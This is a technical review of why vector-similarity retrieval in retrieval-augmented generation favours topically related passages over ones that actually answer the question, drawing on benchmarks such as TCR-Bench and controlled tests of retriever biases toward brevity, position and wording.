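# Why embedding-similarity retrieval fails to identify usable evidence in retrieval-augmented generation

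## How a vector search chooses passages and what an answer needs from them

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model receives a question along with text that a search has found, and uses both to answer. Without that text, the model has only what it learned in training (its parametric knowledge), which stops at a cut-off date and excludes private documents. Usually, a trained model converts the question and each stored passage into vectors, which are lists of numbers, and the search returns the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's. But a passage can be close to the question by this measure, and name all the right people, without containing the answer.

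Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, illustrate this with one question, "When was *Parasite*'s director born?", and three short passages:

- the director passage: Bong Joon-ho directed *Parasite*.
- the birth passage: Bong Joon-ho was born in 1969.
- the award passage: *Parasite* won an award in 2019.

The answer needs the director passage and the birth passage together. The award passage is on the subject and no help at all.

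### From documents to an answer

Before anyone asks a question, software cuts the documents into passages, also called chunks. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, cut the English Wikipedia of December 2018 into blocks of 100 words and put the article's title in front of each, which produced 21,015,324 passages. Fixed lengths can split a sentence in two, so some systems let neighbouring passages overlap. Longer passages avoid some of these cuts, but Shah, Badhe and Kathrotia (2026), in *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework*, explain that when one vector has to represent several themes, the dominant ones obscure the details.

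Next, an embedding model (or encoder) computes each passage's embedding. In 2020 Karpukhin's team used 768 numbers per passage. Google's current model, described in *Gemini Embedding 2* (Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues, 2026), uses up to 3,072. It computes a vector for every word piece in the text, averages these vectors and converts the average to a vector of the final size. The system stores the embeddings in an index and recomputes them only if the documents or the model change.

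When a question arrives, the system embeds it too. The retriever scores the similarity between the question's vector and the passages' vectors and returns the k passages with the highest scores, called the top-k. The system then adds these passages to the prompt with the question, and a language model, called the generator, writes the answer.

For the similarity score most current models use the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

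$$\text{sim}(q,p) = \frac{q \cdot p}{\|q\|\,\|p\|}$$

Here $q$ is the question's embedding, $p$ is the passage's, and $q \cdot p$ is their inner product, the sum of their position-by-position products. The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For vectors of length 1, the cosine and the inner product are equal. Karpukhin and colleagues used the plain inner product after finding that the alternatives did about as well.

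The formula uses only the two finished vectors. Karpukhin's team acknowledged that richer comparisons exist, but chose a score that lets a system compute all passage vectors in advance. *RocketQA* (2020), which describes another early retriever of this kind, gives the same reason for encoding question and passage separately. Computing the vectors in advance makes sense with 21 million passages, but it means that the birth passage gets its vector before anyone has asked about Bong's age, and that the same vector is used for every question.

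Other retrievers strike the bargain differently. BM25, the standard keyword method, scores a passage by the words it shares with the question and weights rare words more heavily. It has trouble when the wording differs: asked for the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings*, it may miss a passage about the "villain" Sauron, and this is where embeddings help. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, Karpukhin's dense retriever put a passage containing the answer in its top 20 for 78.4% of questions, against 59.1% for BM25. On SQuAD, where people wrote the questions while looking at the passage and so reused its words, BM25 won, 68.8% to 63.2%. (Both figures count a success whenever the answer string turns up in a passage. That is weaker than the passage supporting the answer.)

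A cross-encoder does not use precomputed vectors. It processes the question and passage as one text, so every word in one can affect how the model interprets every word in the other, but it must run again for each pair. Systems therefore mostly use it as a reranker, which reorders the short list from a faster first search. *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes rerankers built at Alibaba. These are language models that score whether a passage fits the question by the weight they put on "yes" against "no". Late interaction falls between vector search and cross-encoding. ColBERT, the best-known example, stores one vector per word piece, finds the best match in the passage for each piece of the question, and adds up the match scores.

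### What training makes of closeness

The cosine formula leaves open which texts end up near which. Training settles that, and the usual method is contrastive: the training data pair each question with a positive passage, one that counts as a match, and with negatives that do not. Wischounig, Abdallah and Jatowt (2026), in *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval*, give the common loss function, InfoNCE, as

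$$L = -\log \frac{\exp(\text{sim}(q,p^+)/\tau)}{\sum_{p \in S} \exp(\text{sim}(q,p)/\tau)}$$

where $p^+$ is the positive, $S$ holds the positive and all the negatives, and the temperature $\tau$ is a small number that magnifies differences between scores. The loss approaches zero as the positive pulls ahead of everything else in $S$. Training adjusts the encoder to lower it, which draws positives towards their questions and pushes negatives away.

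This loss depends only on the differences between passage scores, so adding 0.2 to every score for a question leaves it unchanged. Training therefore optimizes how the model ranks passages, and a score of 0.7 has no fixed meaning by itself.

The choice of negatives strongly affects what an encoder learns. *Yalda-Embedding* (2026), which describes a recent Persian model, uses a temperature of 0.05. At that temperature, if the positive scores 0.80 and 127 passages about other subjects all score 0.30, the loss is about 0.006, which leaves the encoder almost nothing to learn. If one of those 127 is replaced with a passage on the right subject that lacks the answer and scores 0.78, the loss rises to about 0.52, some ninety times as much. Training does little to teach an encoder to tell the birth passage from the award passage unless the training data contains contrasts of that kind.

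Many of the contrasts in training are easier than that. The cheapest negatives are "in-batch" ones: the encoder processes a batch of questions together, and each question's positive doubles as a negative for all the others. Because the batch is a random draw, *Phrase Retrieval Learns Passage Retrieval, Too* (2021) points out, a model can usually reject such passages by their topic alone. Karpukhin's team added one harder negative per question, a passage that BM25 ranked high and that did not contain the answer. Later methods let the half-trained retriever search the collection and used its own near misses. The gains are real. On MS MARCO, a collection of web search questions, Wischounig and colleagues report a score of 0.261 with random in-batch negatives, 0.299 with BM25 negatives and 0.330 with the retriever's own. (The score averages one divided by the rank of the first correct passage,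 and counts only the top ten.)

Some hard negatives are mislabelled. Nobody has labelled every passage in a large collection, so a top-ranked passage without a label may well answer the question. *RocketQA* estimates that about 70% of such passages are in fact positives. Training on these false negatives penalizes the encoder for scoring real answers highly, so most recipes now filter them out. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026), on a late-interaction model for page images, keeps a negative only if it scores below 95% of the positive's score. Zhang and colleagues ignore texts from the same batch that score more than 0.1 above the positive. Because both rules use only the score, they remove unlabelled answers but presumably also some answerless passages that the encoder wrongly scores highest, which are the ones a RAG system most needs it to score low. *RocketQA* instead has a cross-encoder reread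 the mined negatives and decide which to drop, which is slower but looks better on this point.

A passage labelled as positive in training also may not answer its question. For three of their five datasets, Karpukhin's team had only questions and answers, so they used the highest-ranked BM25 passage that contained the answer string as the positive. A passage that shares words with the *Parasite* question and mentions 1969 would qualify even if 1969 is the date of something else. The Alibaba team had a language model write about 150 million training pairs. For the second stage of training, they selected about 12 million with a cosine similarity above 0.7, which favours pairs whose embeddings were already close.

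"Close" therefore comes to mean roughly "this text goes with this question better than most other texts do". Instructing the encoder to retrieve answers does not obviously change that. *Yalda-Embedding* puts an instruction in front of every question to retrieve passages "that answer the query", but its own contrastive training uses only in-batch negatives. Any finer distinctions the model draws must come from elsewhere, such as the Alibaba model it started from.

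### Relevance and what lies beyond it

Librarians and information scientists were debating relevance long before embeddings existed. In 1971 William Cooper proposed a definition borrowed from logic, which Mizzaro (1997) describes in *Relevance*, a history of the concept. A sentence is relevant to a conclusion if it belongs to a minimal set of premises from which the conclusion, or its negation, follows. A set is minimal if removing any premise breaks the inference. In the *Parasite* example, the director passage and the birth passage together show that the film's director was born in 1969. Neither is enough alone, so both are relevant. The award passage is not relevant because it belongs to no such set.

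In 1973 Cooper distinguished this "logical relevance" from utility, meaning usefulness to the person who asked, which also depends on things like accuracy, credibility and recency. He wanted to measure retrieval systems by their utility. Buckland (1983), in *Relatedness, Relevance and Responsiveness in Retrieval Systems*, argued against using utility as the measure and distinguished responsiveness, pertinence and beneficiality, all of which people had been calling relevance.

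Later accounts somewhat simplify Cooper's notion of logical relevance. The tutorial *Beyond Relevance* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) traces the split between relevance and utility to the 1971 paper and describes relevance there as whether information pertains to the subject of the query. Mizzaro also equates logical relevance with topicality. Cooper's premise-set definition requires much more than that. Still, the field optimised for topical relevance for decades. The tutorial convincingly explains this by noting that annotators can judge whether a text is on a subject, while usefulness depends on a person's situation and is hard to observe.

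For RAG it helps to keep four properties apart. Topical relevance is the weakest, and all three *Parasite* passages have it.

A source is answerable if it alone contains enough information to answer the question. *Semantically Similar, Yet Not Answerable* (Tian, Li et al., 2026) illustrates how this differs from similarity, using two tables and the question of which supplier had deliveries more than two weeks overdue in the third quarter of 2023. One table lists suppliers for that quarter and contains the answer. The other follows a single supplier over different periods and has an entry of 14 days, which resembles "two weeks" but belongs to the wrong period. In the illustration, the wrong table scores 0.89 and the right one 0.88.

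Retrieved passages are sufficient if, taken together, they contain everything needed to derive a complete answer, including intermediate facts. No single *Parasite* passage has answerability, but two of them together are sufficient. This is often the case for questions that take more than one step to answer.

Usefulness, the modern version of Cooper's utility, depends on the reader, which in RAG is the generator. In *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) count a passage as useful to a model if the model answers more accurately with it than with no passage. They compared four language models and found that each did best with the passages useful to that model. Passages that human annotators had marked as evidence were often second best. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, if the generator can already give Bong's birth date correctly,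 the passage stating it is useless to the generator, even though a person checking the answer would want to see it. That seems a good reason to test for sufficiency first. Chen and colleagues similarly argue that whether passages answer a question depends on the question and the passages, not on which model reads them.

### How a returned set falls short

A vector search sorts passages by score and returns the top k, even when the answer is nowhere in the index. If the birth passage is deleted and the search is asked for two passages, it will return the director passage and the award passage, just as it would return a complete pair. Setting a minimum score may not fix this, because the loss function gives no reason to expect one cut-off to suit every question.

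The returned set can fail in different ways, often at once. One is to include non-responsive passages, like the award passage, which are on topic but don't help answer the question. There is some reason to expect such passages near the top. The award passage names *Parasite*, as the question does, while the birth passage doesn't mention the film or the word "director" and shares little with the question beyond "born".

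Passages that repeat the same fact take up places in the retrieved set without adding information. Three reviews that each credit Bong with directing *Parasite* would all lie close to the question, but the second and third would add nothing to the first. Each review is a reasonable choice on its own, and a retriever that scores passages one at a time can't detect the overlap.

A set of passages is incomplete if it lacks something the answer depends on. With the passage naming the director of *Parasite* but not the one about the director's birth, the set doesn't provide the birth year. With only the birth passage, a generator can still give the right year if its parametric knowledge includes who directed the film, but the retrieved text supports only half of that answer. Generators often answer even when the passages are insufficient, so a fluent answer doesn't show that the set was complete.

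One can check a RAG system in the order it processes a question. The first step is to test whether the retriever ranks passages that answer the question above passages that are only related to it. The second is to find what raises the similarity score and whether the fault lies in the vectors themselves or in their training. The third is to examine the returned passages as a group, to see whether they repeat one another and whether they contain enough to answer the question. The fourth is to examine how weak passages affect the generated answer and whether that answer agrees with its sources. Choosing a repair comes last because it depends on which tests the system failed.

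## Testing whether the retriever separates answers from related text

When a retriever misses the right passage, it may have returned a passage on another subject or last year's version of the right one. Most test collections don't distinguish between these failures, because they mark one passage per question as correct and count how often the retriever finds it. A test that does distinguish between them needs, for each question, one source that answers it (the target) and several near-identical sources that don't (its siblings). For "When was Bong Joon-ho born?", the target could be an encyclopedia entry on Bong, and the siblings could be an older version of the entry without the date and the entries on other Korean directors.

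### How TCR-Bench makes its near-copies

Tian and colleagues, whose two supplier tables appear above, built a benchmark called TCR-Bench on this plan. Tables suit the purpose because a program can run a question's conditions against every table to find which tables yield an answer. They took the tables from Spider and BIRD, two public collections of databases with questions about them, and wrote 209 questions with one to three conditions each. Of these, 98 look up a single value, 55 filter rows by a comparison (such as more than 29 gold medals), and 56 require a sum, average, minimum or maximum over the filtered rows.

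Each question's target and siblings come from the same source table. To make a sibling, the team did one of three things:

- removed a column that the question needs
- deleted 30% to 70% of the rows, including any that would give the answer, and added other rows if the table became too short
- drew a new set of rows under the same kind of columns, again without the answer

The 637 tables each contain roughly 6,500 to 7,800 tokens (word pieces), so length does little to distinguish them. Some tables are used for several questions, and each group contains three to eight tables.

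The team also tried to keep the retriever from relying on shared wording. They used a language model to reword questions and column names, and they rewrote some dates and numbers, such as 15000 as "15k" or 102 as "one hundred and two". People checked the rewording and corrected about 5% of it.

### Group recall, target recall and their ratio

Three measures come out of this design. Group recall is the share of questions for which the first result belongs to the right group. Target recall is the share for which the first result is the target itself. Dividing one by the other shows how often the retriever picks the target once it has reached the group:

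$$\text{discrimination ratio} = \frac{\text{target recall}}{\text{group recall}}$$

For longer lists, target recall at five counts a question as a success if the target is anywhere in the top five.

The main comparison used seven embedding models. Tian and colleagues single out the largest of Alibaba's Qwen3 embedding models, with 8 billion parameters, as the strongest. It put the right group first for 140 of the 209 questions (67.0%) and the target first for only 38 (18.2%). The target therefore came first in a fraction 0.271 of the questions that reached the right group, and a sibling came first in the other 102.

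Random guessing would do about as well as the model. Picking a table at random from the right group would score 0.221 on average. The retrievers were fairly good at rejecting siblings with a missing column, and ruling those out before guessing would raise the score to 0.298. Both figures fall within the 95% confidence interval for the model's ratio (0.200 to 0.346), so the result gives no evidence that the model can tell the target from a sibling with the same columns.

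The ratio means little when group recall is very low. BM25 has a perfect ratio of 1.000 on TCR-Bench because it reached the right group for only one question and happened to find the target there. The rewording probably explains much of BM25's low group recall, so this result is weak evidence of how keyword search performs on ordinary documents.

| Collection | Embedding model | Group recall | Target recall | Ratio | Ratio from guessing |
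|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCR-Bench | Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 0.627 | 0.182 | 0.290 | 0.221 or 0.298 |
| TCR-Bench | Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.684 | 0.172 | 0.252 | 0.221 or 0.298 |
| TCR-Bench | Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.670 | 0.182 | 0.271 | 0.221 or 0.298 |
| TCR-Bench | Jina v4 | 0.641 | 0.163 | 0.254 | 0.221 or 0.298 |
| Real-TCR | Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.909 | 0.039 | 0.043 | 0.047 |
| Real-TCR | Jina v4 | 0.948 | 0.143 | 0.151 | 0.047 |
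| Real-TCR | Stella | 0.870 | 0.104 | 0.119 | 0.047 |

Larger models were no better at picking the target. Increasing model size from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters raised target recall at five from 0.555 to 0.665, but the top five results can include most of a group, so a model can improve on this measure just by finding groups more reliably. Tian and colleagues describe "modest gains" in the ratio, but their figures in the table above show none.

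Other kinds of first-stage search helped a little at most. The best late-interaction model had a ratio of 0.225, and a mix of embeddings and BM25 had 0.312. Storing one vector per table row and scoring each table by its best row did better, with a ratio of 0.407, and ranked the target first for 28.2% of questions. A reranker that processed the question and table together ranked the target first for 57.4%, so the tables contain the information needed to tell them apart.

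### Tables that nobody edited

The siblings in TCR-Bench are artificial, and real archives may not contain eight tables that differ only in which rows someone deleted. The team therefore built Real-TCR, a set of 77 questions and 217 tables, from the operational records of an industry partner, whose staff wrote the questions and marked which tables answered them. Its siblings are tables that the organization already kept separately, for example by period or department.

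Finding the right group was easier on Real-TCR, but finding the right table was harder. Jina's model found the right group for 73 of the 77 questions and the right table for 11. Because the groups are large, 11 is still about three times what guessing would give, so the model does detect some difference between sibling tables. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model found the right table for 3 questions, which is no better than guessing. Real-TCR is small, and nobody else can rerun the test because the partner's contract keeps the data private. It does answer the objection, though, because an organization that files the same form every month has dozens of sibling tables.

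### What the misses do to the answers

Tian and colleagues also gave the retrieved tables to a generator, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and scored its answers by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missing and wrong items. Given only the target table, the generator scored 0.755. With no table it scored 0.014, so it could not answer from its training alone. With the five tables that the 8-billion-parameter retriever ranked highest, it scored 0.330.

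Part of that fall comes from questions for which the target wasn't retrieved. The target was among the five retrieved tables for 66.5% of questions. If the generator had scored 0.755 on those, as it did when given the target alone, and zero on the rest, its overall score would have been about 0.50. Its actual score was 0.33, which suggests that the siblings lowered its score even when the target was present. There was no such loss when only one table was retrieved. That table was the target for 18.2% of questions, and the generator scored 0.139, almost exactly the 0.137 expected from multiplying 18.2% by 0.755.

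Results also varied by question type. For lookups of a single value, F1 fell from 0.884 with the target table to 0.486 with five retrieved tables. For sums and averages, it fell from 0.571 to 0.179, but the generator often failed on these questions even when given the right table, and better retrieval can't fix those failures.

### What the embeddings respond to

The team then changed one thing at a time to see what affects the similarity score. They mostly used the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and Stella, an English embedding model with 1.5 billion parameters.

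Table formatting explains little of the failure. Across six formats, from HTML to plain sentences, the Qwen3 model's target recall stayed between 0.186 and 0.257 on a subset of the lookup questions. The team calls retrieval broadly stable for both models, but that seems less true of Stella, whose recall rose from 0.086 with HTML tables to 0.314 when each row became a sentence. Even in that best case, Stella failed to rank the right table first for more than two thirds of the questions.

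Another experiment compared rows written out in full with shorter versions that kept only the columns needed to identify each row. The shorter versions contained enough for the question, but retrieval got worse, with the Qwen3 model's target recall at five falling from 0.800 to 0.703. Tian and colleagues conclude that the embeddings favour the volume of content over sufficiency. Their breakdown supports the narrower conclusion that the extra detail helped the model find the right group but not choose within it. With the shorter versions, group recall fell from 0.987 to 0.865, while the ratio hardly moved, from 0.235 to 0.261.

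Table length also affects retrieval. In searches within the target table, the Qwen3 model ranked the right row first for 87.1% of questions when each row had its own vector. When ten rows shared a vector, it ranked the right block first for 38.7%. Cutting tables to a sixteenth of their rows, while keeping the rows with the answer, raised recall of the target table from 0.172 to 0.254. A single vector for a long table therefore captures less of the relevant row, but even with shortened tables, the right table did not rank first for about three in four questions.

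To test single facts, the team paired each table with a copy in which the cells that held the answer were replaced with other values from the same column. When the Qwen3 model's first result was one of the pair, it was the original 58% of the time, while chance would give 50%. When the copy kept every cell but had a generic column name such as "Column_2", the original ranked higher 81% of the time. Losing a heading therefore affected the ranking more than losing the answer did. Position may explain part of this, since headings come at the start of the text. When two tables both held the answer, the model ranked the one with the relevant row at the top above the one with it in the middle 83% of the time.

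Many answers depend on which values share a row. The team labelled every cell with its row number and then shuffled the values within each column, so a supplier's name could appear beside another supplier's delay. Target recall for the Qwen3 model fell only from 0.371 to 0.314 with mixed formats, and rose from 0.314 to 0.371 with HTML. This is weaker evidence than the cell replacements because the row labels moved with the values, so a very careful reader could still have reconstructed the rows.

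All of this is visible in the geometry. Cosine distance (one minus the cosine) averages between 0.40 and 0.55 for pairs of tables from the whole collection, so the model has not squeezed everything into one spot. Within a group, the typical distance is only about 0.1. For a question $q$ with target $t$ and siblings $s$, the margin

$$\Delta_q = \cos(q,t) - \max_{s}\,\cos(q,s)$$

is positive when the target scores above every sibling. Its average was negative for every model the team measured, mostly between −0.02 and −0.03, and the target came out ahead for only 21% to 29% of questions. The score differences that decide the answer are thus tiny compared with those that separate one subject from another.

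### How far this carries over to prose

No one seems to have run exactly this test on ordinary prose at scale, but several experiments come close. Schimanski, Lewandowski and colleagues (2026), in *UsefulBench*, had three professional analysts read 15 corporate sustainability reports with 64 queries. The analysts gave each passage they found one label for relevance and another for usefulness, both from 0 to 2. A passage on why a company measures its carbon emissions is relevant to a query about those emissions, but only a passage with the figure is really useful. (Here usefulness is the analysts' judgement of concrete value, so it is closer to answerability than to the generator-dependent usefulness described earlier.)

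Of the 1,061 labelled passages, 652 were highly relevant. The analysts rated 400 of these highly useful, 243 partly useful and 9 not useful. Nearly four in ten highly relevant passages were therefore not rated highly useful, even though the analysts had been looking for useful material.

Schimanski and colleagues ranked all the passages in each report and scored the rankings by nDCG, a measure from 0 to 1 that rewards placing the best-labelled passages highest. The embedding model BGE-M3 scored 0.497 against the relevance labels and 0.478 against the usefulness labels. BM25 scored 0.440 and 0.423. They take this as confirmation that similarity search aligns more with relevance than with usefulness, and every conventional method did score higher on relevance. But the gap is small, and some of it may arise because fewer passages count as useful, which makes them harder for any retriever to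 find. This setup also mostly tests whether a retriever can find the topic within a long report. Ranking only the 652 highly relevant passages against each other would be closer to what TCR-Bench does.

*Coverage Under Contradiction* (Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) isolates single claims better by using edited prose. The researchers took documents that support a known claim and had a language model reverse only that claim. One edit changed a statement that a child's white blood cell count "will return to normal" after an infection to one that it often remains elevated. They made 63,372 such pairs and compared the scores of both versions for the same query. When the edit changed less than 2% of the text, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored the original higher in 58% of pairs and a Jina model did so in 56%. Scores typically differed by about 0.01 or less. BM25 scored the original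 higher in 84%.

BM25 does not measure whether a claim is true, so it presumably favors one version because the edits removed words that the query contains. A near-even split is not an error in itself, since both versions are on the topic of the query. But the tables show that reversing a claim barely changes an embedding's score, so the score is of little help when the answer depends on that claim.

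With ordinary, unedited documents, the file can serve as the group and the passage as the target. *A Comparative Study of Language Models for Khmer Retrieval-Augmented Question Answering* (2026) reports results at both levels for 200 questions. BGE-M3's top three results included a passage from the right file for 70% of the questions and the right passage for 28.5%, a ratio of 0.41. The other two models had ratios of 0.33 and 0.28. These ratios have no chance level for comparison, and a neighbouring passage may sometimes have contained the answer too. The model with the lowest hit rate also had the highest cosine scores for its top results, which is another reason not to treat a high cosine score as a sign of success.

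The table results probably apply most directly to prose that follows a template. *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets* (2025) describes a pool of 362 documents in which retrievers often returned passages from the wrong non-disclosure agreement. The project's legal experts suspected that the cause was the agreements' standard wording, which varies little beyond a few details. Company filings have the same problem. *Hierarchical Retrieval with Evidence Curation for Open-Domain Financial Question Answering* (Choe, Kim and Jung, 2025) attributes retrievers' confusion of near-duplicate text to repeated boilerplate and similar tables, and *FinSAgent* (2026) notes that a generic risk statement can score highly without being valid evidence for the company in question. An encyclopedia has fewer near-duplicate passages, so a retriever that can't tell them apart will make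 fewer mistakes there. The exact ratios from TCR-Bench are unlikely to hold elsewhere, because they depend on the size of the groups and on how alike their members are.

### Building the test on one's own documents

The questions should come from real use where possible, and each has to include the details that distinguish its target passage from similar ones. "What was the company's revenue?" has ten right answers in an archive of ten annual reports. The target passage also has to answer the question when read alone. If it gives a revenue figure but the company and year are on the previous page, no retriever can recognize it from its text, and the failure comes from how the software split the document.

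Natural siblings are the best to start with because the system will encounter them in use. Examples include the same section in another year's report, the same clause in another client's contract, and the superseded version of a policy. Where these are scarce, one can edit copies of the target. Abrishamchian and colleagues find the exact words that support the answer, rewrite only those, and then check that they are gone and that the rest still reads as before. Deleting the sentence also works, but it makes the sibling shorter, which may affect the retriever's scores. It is sensible to report results for natural and edited siblings separately.

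The next step is to check that the siblings really lack the answer. Skipping this check can ruin the test, because a retriever that ranks a sibling first will be marked wrong even if that sibling also contains the answer. The mislabelled hard negatives described earlier are the same problem in training data. *Hard Negatives, Hard Lessons* (2025) reports that up to 56% of the training questions from MS MARCO had at least one mislabelled hard negative.

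A language model is a better first filter than a search for the answer string, which can miss passages that only imply the answer. A search for "1969" would miss a passage saying that Bong turned 50 in 2019, even though a reader could calculate his birth year from it. In *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs* (2025), the judging model is given the question and the reference answer, and counts a passage only if it contains the information needed to answer. The check should also cover material outside the group. Tian and colleagues ran each question's conditions against all 637 tables, then used several similarity measures to find the most likely matches outside the group. They read those by hand and dropped ambiguous cases.

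People still need to read a sample. Schimanski and colleagues had two analysts review 50 cases where a language model's label differed from the human one. The analysts agreed that the model's label was plainly wrong in 60% of the cases and that the human label was plainly wrong in 6%. Human readers also disagree with each other. Two annotators read 120 of the edited pairs from Abrishamchian and colleagues, and one found that the edit had removed support for the original claim in 88% of them, while the other found this in 58%. A written rule helps, for example on whether to count an answer that the reader has to infer.

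Once the groups are in place, the measures are easy to compute. The chance level is one divided by the group size, averaged over the questions. Only questions for which the retriever reaches the right group count towards the ratio, so the test needs more questions than one might expect. With 140 qualifying questions, a ratio near 0.3 is uncertain by about 0.08 in either direction, and reducing that to 0.05 takes roughly 320.

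If group recall is low, the retriever isn't finding passages on the right subject, and better discrimination among siblings won't help much. To locate search failures in long documents, *Decomposing Retrieval Failures in RAG for Long-Document Financial Question Answering* (Kobeissi and Langlais, 2026) runs each question three times: over the whole collection, over the correct filing only, and over the correct pages only. If results improve sharply when the search is confined to the correct filing, the retriever was selecting the wrong filings. If they improve only when it is confined to the correct pages, the retriever was finding the right filing but not the right pages within it. It also helps to run the generator with the target alone and with no passage at all, as the table study did. A poor score with the target means that the generator fails even when it has the evidence. A good score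 with no passage means that it can answer without retrieval, so the questions need replacing before answer scores can be used to evaluate the retriever.

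## Finding out what raises the similarity score

When a retriever ranks a sibling above the target, the two passages usually differ in several ways at once. The sibling may be shorter, name the subject more often or share more words with the question. To find out which difference raises the score, one can write two versions of a passage that differ in only one property, score both against the same question, and repeat this for many questions. If the same kind of version scores higher nearly every time, that difference raises the score.

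In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) ran a series of such tests. They used Re-DocRED, a collection of Wikipedia articles in which annotators have marked facts as a subject, a relation and an object, such as Albert Einstein, "educated at" and the University of Zurich. A template turns each fact into a question ("Where was Albert Einstein educated?") whose answer is the object. They kept only questions for which a single sentence in the article, the evidence sentence, contained both the subject and the answer. They could then move that sentence around, or surround it with sentences from the same article that mention neither the subject nor the answer.

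Each test used 250 questions and six dense retrievers released between 2021 and 2023.

| Property | First version | Second version | Which scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Evidence sentence, then neutral sentences | Another sentence naming the subject, then the same neutral sentences | The first for the strongest retrievers, the second for Contriever without supervised training |
| Position | Evidence sentence at the start | Evidence sentence at the end | The first |
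| Exact wording | Subject's name as in the question | A longer form of the same name | The first |
| Brevity | Evidence sentence alone | Evidence sentence plus the rest of the document | The first |
| Repetition | Evidence sentence plus two others naming the subject | Evidence sentence plus two that do not | The first |

Fayyaz and colleagues summarized each test with a paired t-statistic:

$$t = \frac{\bar{d}}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

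Here $\bar{d}$ is the average difference between the two versions' scores, $s$ is the standard deviation of those differences, and $n$ is the number of pairs. With 250 pairs, an average difference of only an eighth of a standard deviation gives a t of about 1.97, the threshold for significance at the usual 5% level. For exact wording, t ranged from 13.3 to 17.2, which corresponds to an average difference of about one standard deviation. A high t therefore means that the preference is consistent, but it doesn't measure how many places a passage would gain or lose in a ranking.

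### One property at a time

Fayyaz and colleagues found in their answer test that the better retrievers scored the version with the answer higher, although they write that retrievers favour surface features while "ignoring the answer's presence". The effect was often weaker than that of position, brevity or wording, and it may not come from the answer itself. For the question about Leonessa's sister city, one version begins with the statement that Leonessa "is twinned with the French town of Gonesse", and the other gives Leonessa's location in Italy. A retriever could score the first higher because "twinned" matches "sister city", even if the name Gonesse had no effect on the score.

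In the other four tests both versions contain the answer, so neither choice is wrong. Ranking the shorter one first is arguably better, because it takes up less of the generator's prompt. Favoring repetition is also partly defensible, because a passage with three sentences about a person is more about that person than a passage with one. These preferences do harm when the passage they favor doesn't contain the answer.

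In the wording test, for the question "When was Seyhun born?", the retrievers scored a passage beginning "Seyhun" above the same passage beginning "Houshang Seyhoun". This result is harder to excuse, because embeddings are supposed to match different forms of a name better than keyword search does.

### Several properties at once

The team then paired passages so that the preferences favored the one without the answer. For the question of who published the video game *Assassin's Creed Unity*, the answerless passage gives the title twice and adds a sentence saying that the game received mixed reviews. The other passage names the publisher, Ubisoft, in a sentence placed between two copies of the same four sentences about a town in Nigeria.

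Every retriever scored the answerless passage higher in more than 90% of the 250 pairs. The two worst models each scored the passage with the evidence higher in only one pair (0.4%). Of the two models the researchers added for this test, ColBERTv2, which uses late interaction, did so in 7.6% of pairs, and the 8-billion-parameter ReasonIR did so in 8.0%. When the researchers also put a false answer into the short passage, five of the original six retrievers scored that passage higher in every pair.

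The test shows that containing the answer raises a passage's score too little to make up for the unrelated text around it. The percentages don't estimate how often retrievers fail on ordinary documents, because eight of the nine sentences in the evidence passage are about something else, and few documents are like that. A scorer that judged what each passage was mainly about would also choose the short passage.

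### Why surrounding text lowers the score

A simple calculation shows how unrelated text can lower the similarity score of a passage that contains the answer. Suppose an encoder gives each sentence a vector of length 1 and averages these vectors to get the passage's embedding. The evidence sentence has a cosine of 0.8 with the question. Now add $n$ unrelated sentences whose vectors are at right angles to the question, to the evidence sentence and to each other.

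Only the evidence sentence contributes to the inner product with the question, so the average's inner product is $0.8/(n+1)$. The average vector has length $1/\sqrt{n+1}$. Dividing the first by the second gives

$$\cos = \frac{0.8}{\sqrt{n+1}}$$

| Unrelated sentences added | Cosine with the question |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 0.27 |

A short passage that only names the subject, with a cosine of 0.6, scores lower than the evidence sentence alone but higher than the evidence sentence with one unrelated neighbour. In the combined test, the eight neighbours are four sentences used twice. Identical vectors reinforce each other, so under the same assumptions the passage containing the evidence has an even lower cosine of 0.19.

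This example is idealised, since real encoders don't average independent sentences. They compute each word piece's vector from its context, and some take the passage's embedding from a single marker at the start of the text. The embeddings of unrelated texts are also rarely at right angles. If the unrelated sentences had a cosine of 0.3 with the question, with the evidence and with each other, the passage with eight of them would score 0.58. The short passage would still score higher, but only slightly. The calculation shows why the score falls, but it is a poor guide to how far it falls in a particular model.

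Experiments have found this fall. In the table experiments described earlier, retrieval got much worse when ten rows shared a vector. Michail, Psychias and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in prose in *ALEE*. They took English texts with translations into other languages, changed the meaning of one English sentence, and checked whether the translation scored higher with the original than with the altered copy. Accuracy was about 15% lower for paragraphs than for single sentences, although the edit changed only one sentence in each case.

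Averaging can't fully explain these failures, however. ColBERTv2 doesn't represent a passage as a single vector that unrelated sentences could dilute, yet it still failed in more than nine out of ten pairs. Its bias toward the answerless passage was less consistent than the other models', with a t-statistic of about 21, compared with 33 to 42.

### Newer models and unedited documents

*Masking or Mitigating?* (Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) repeated four of the single tests and the combined one, with 200 pairs per single test. It used six retrievers, five from the original study's main comparison plus ColBERTv2. The preferences were significant in 21 of the 24 combinations of retriever and property. Brevity had the largest average t-statistic, at 15.6, while position and repetition were both a little above 5. The results are a useful check on the original study, but they don't extend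 it to other texts, since the pairs came from the same dataset, or to current encoders.

Goyal and colleagues also found a problem with using t to judge a repair. When a language model reworded the questions, the average t fell by 54%, which looks like a large improvement. In the combined test, though, accuracy rose only from 2.0% to 3.6% for one retriever and didn't change for the two others reported. They attribute the drop in t to noise. Rewording made the score differences more variable, and because t divides by their spread, it fell even though the retrievers had become more sensitive to position and repetition. It therefore makes sense to report the average score difference and the share of pairs each version wins alongside t.

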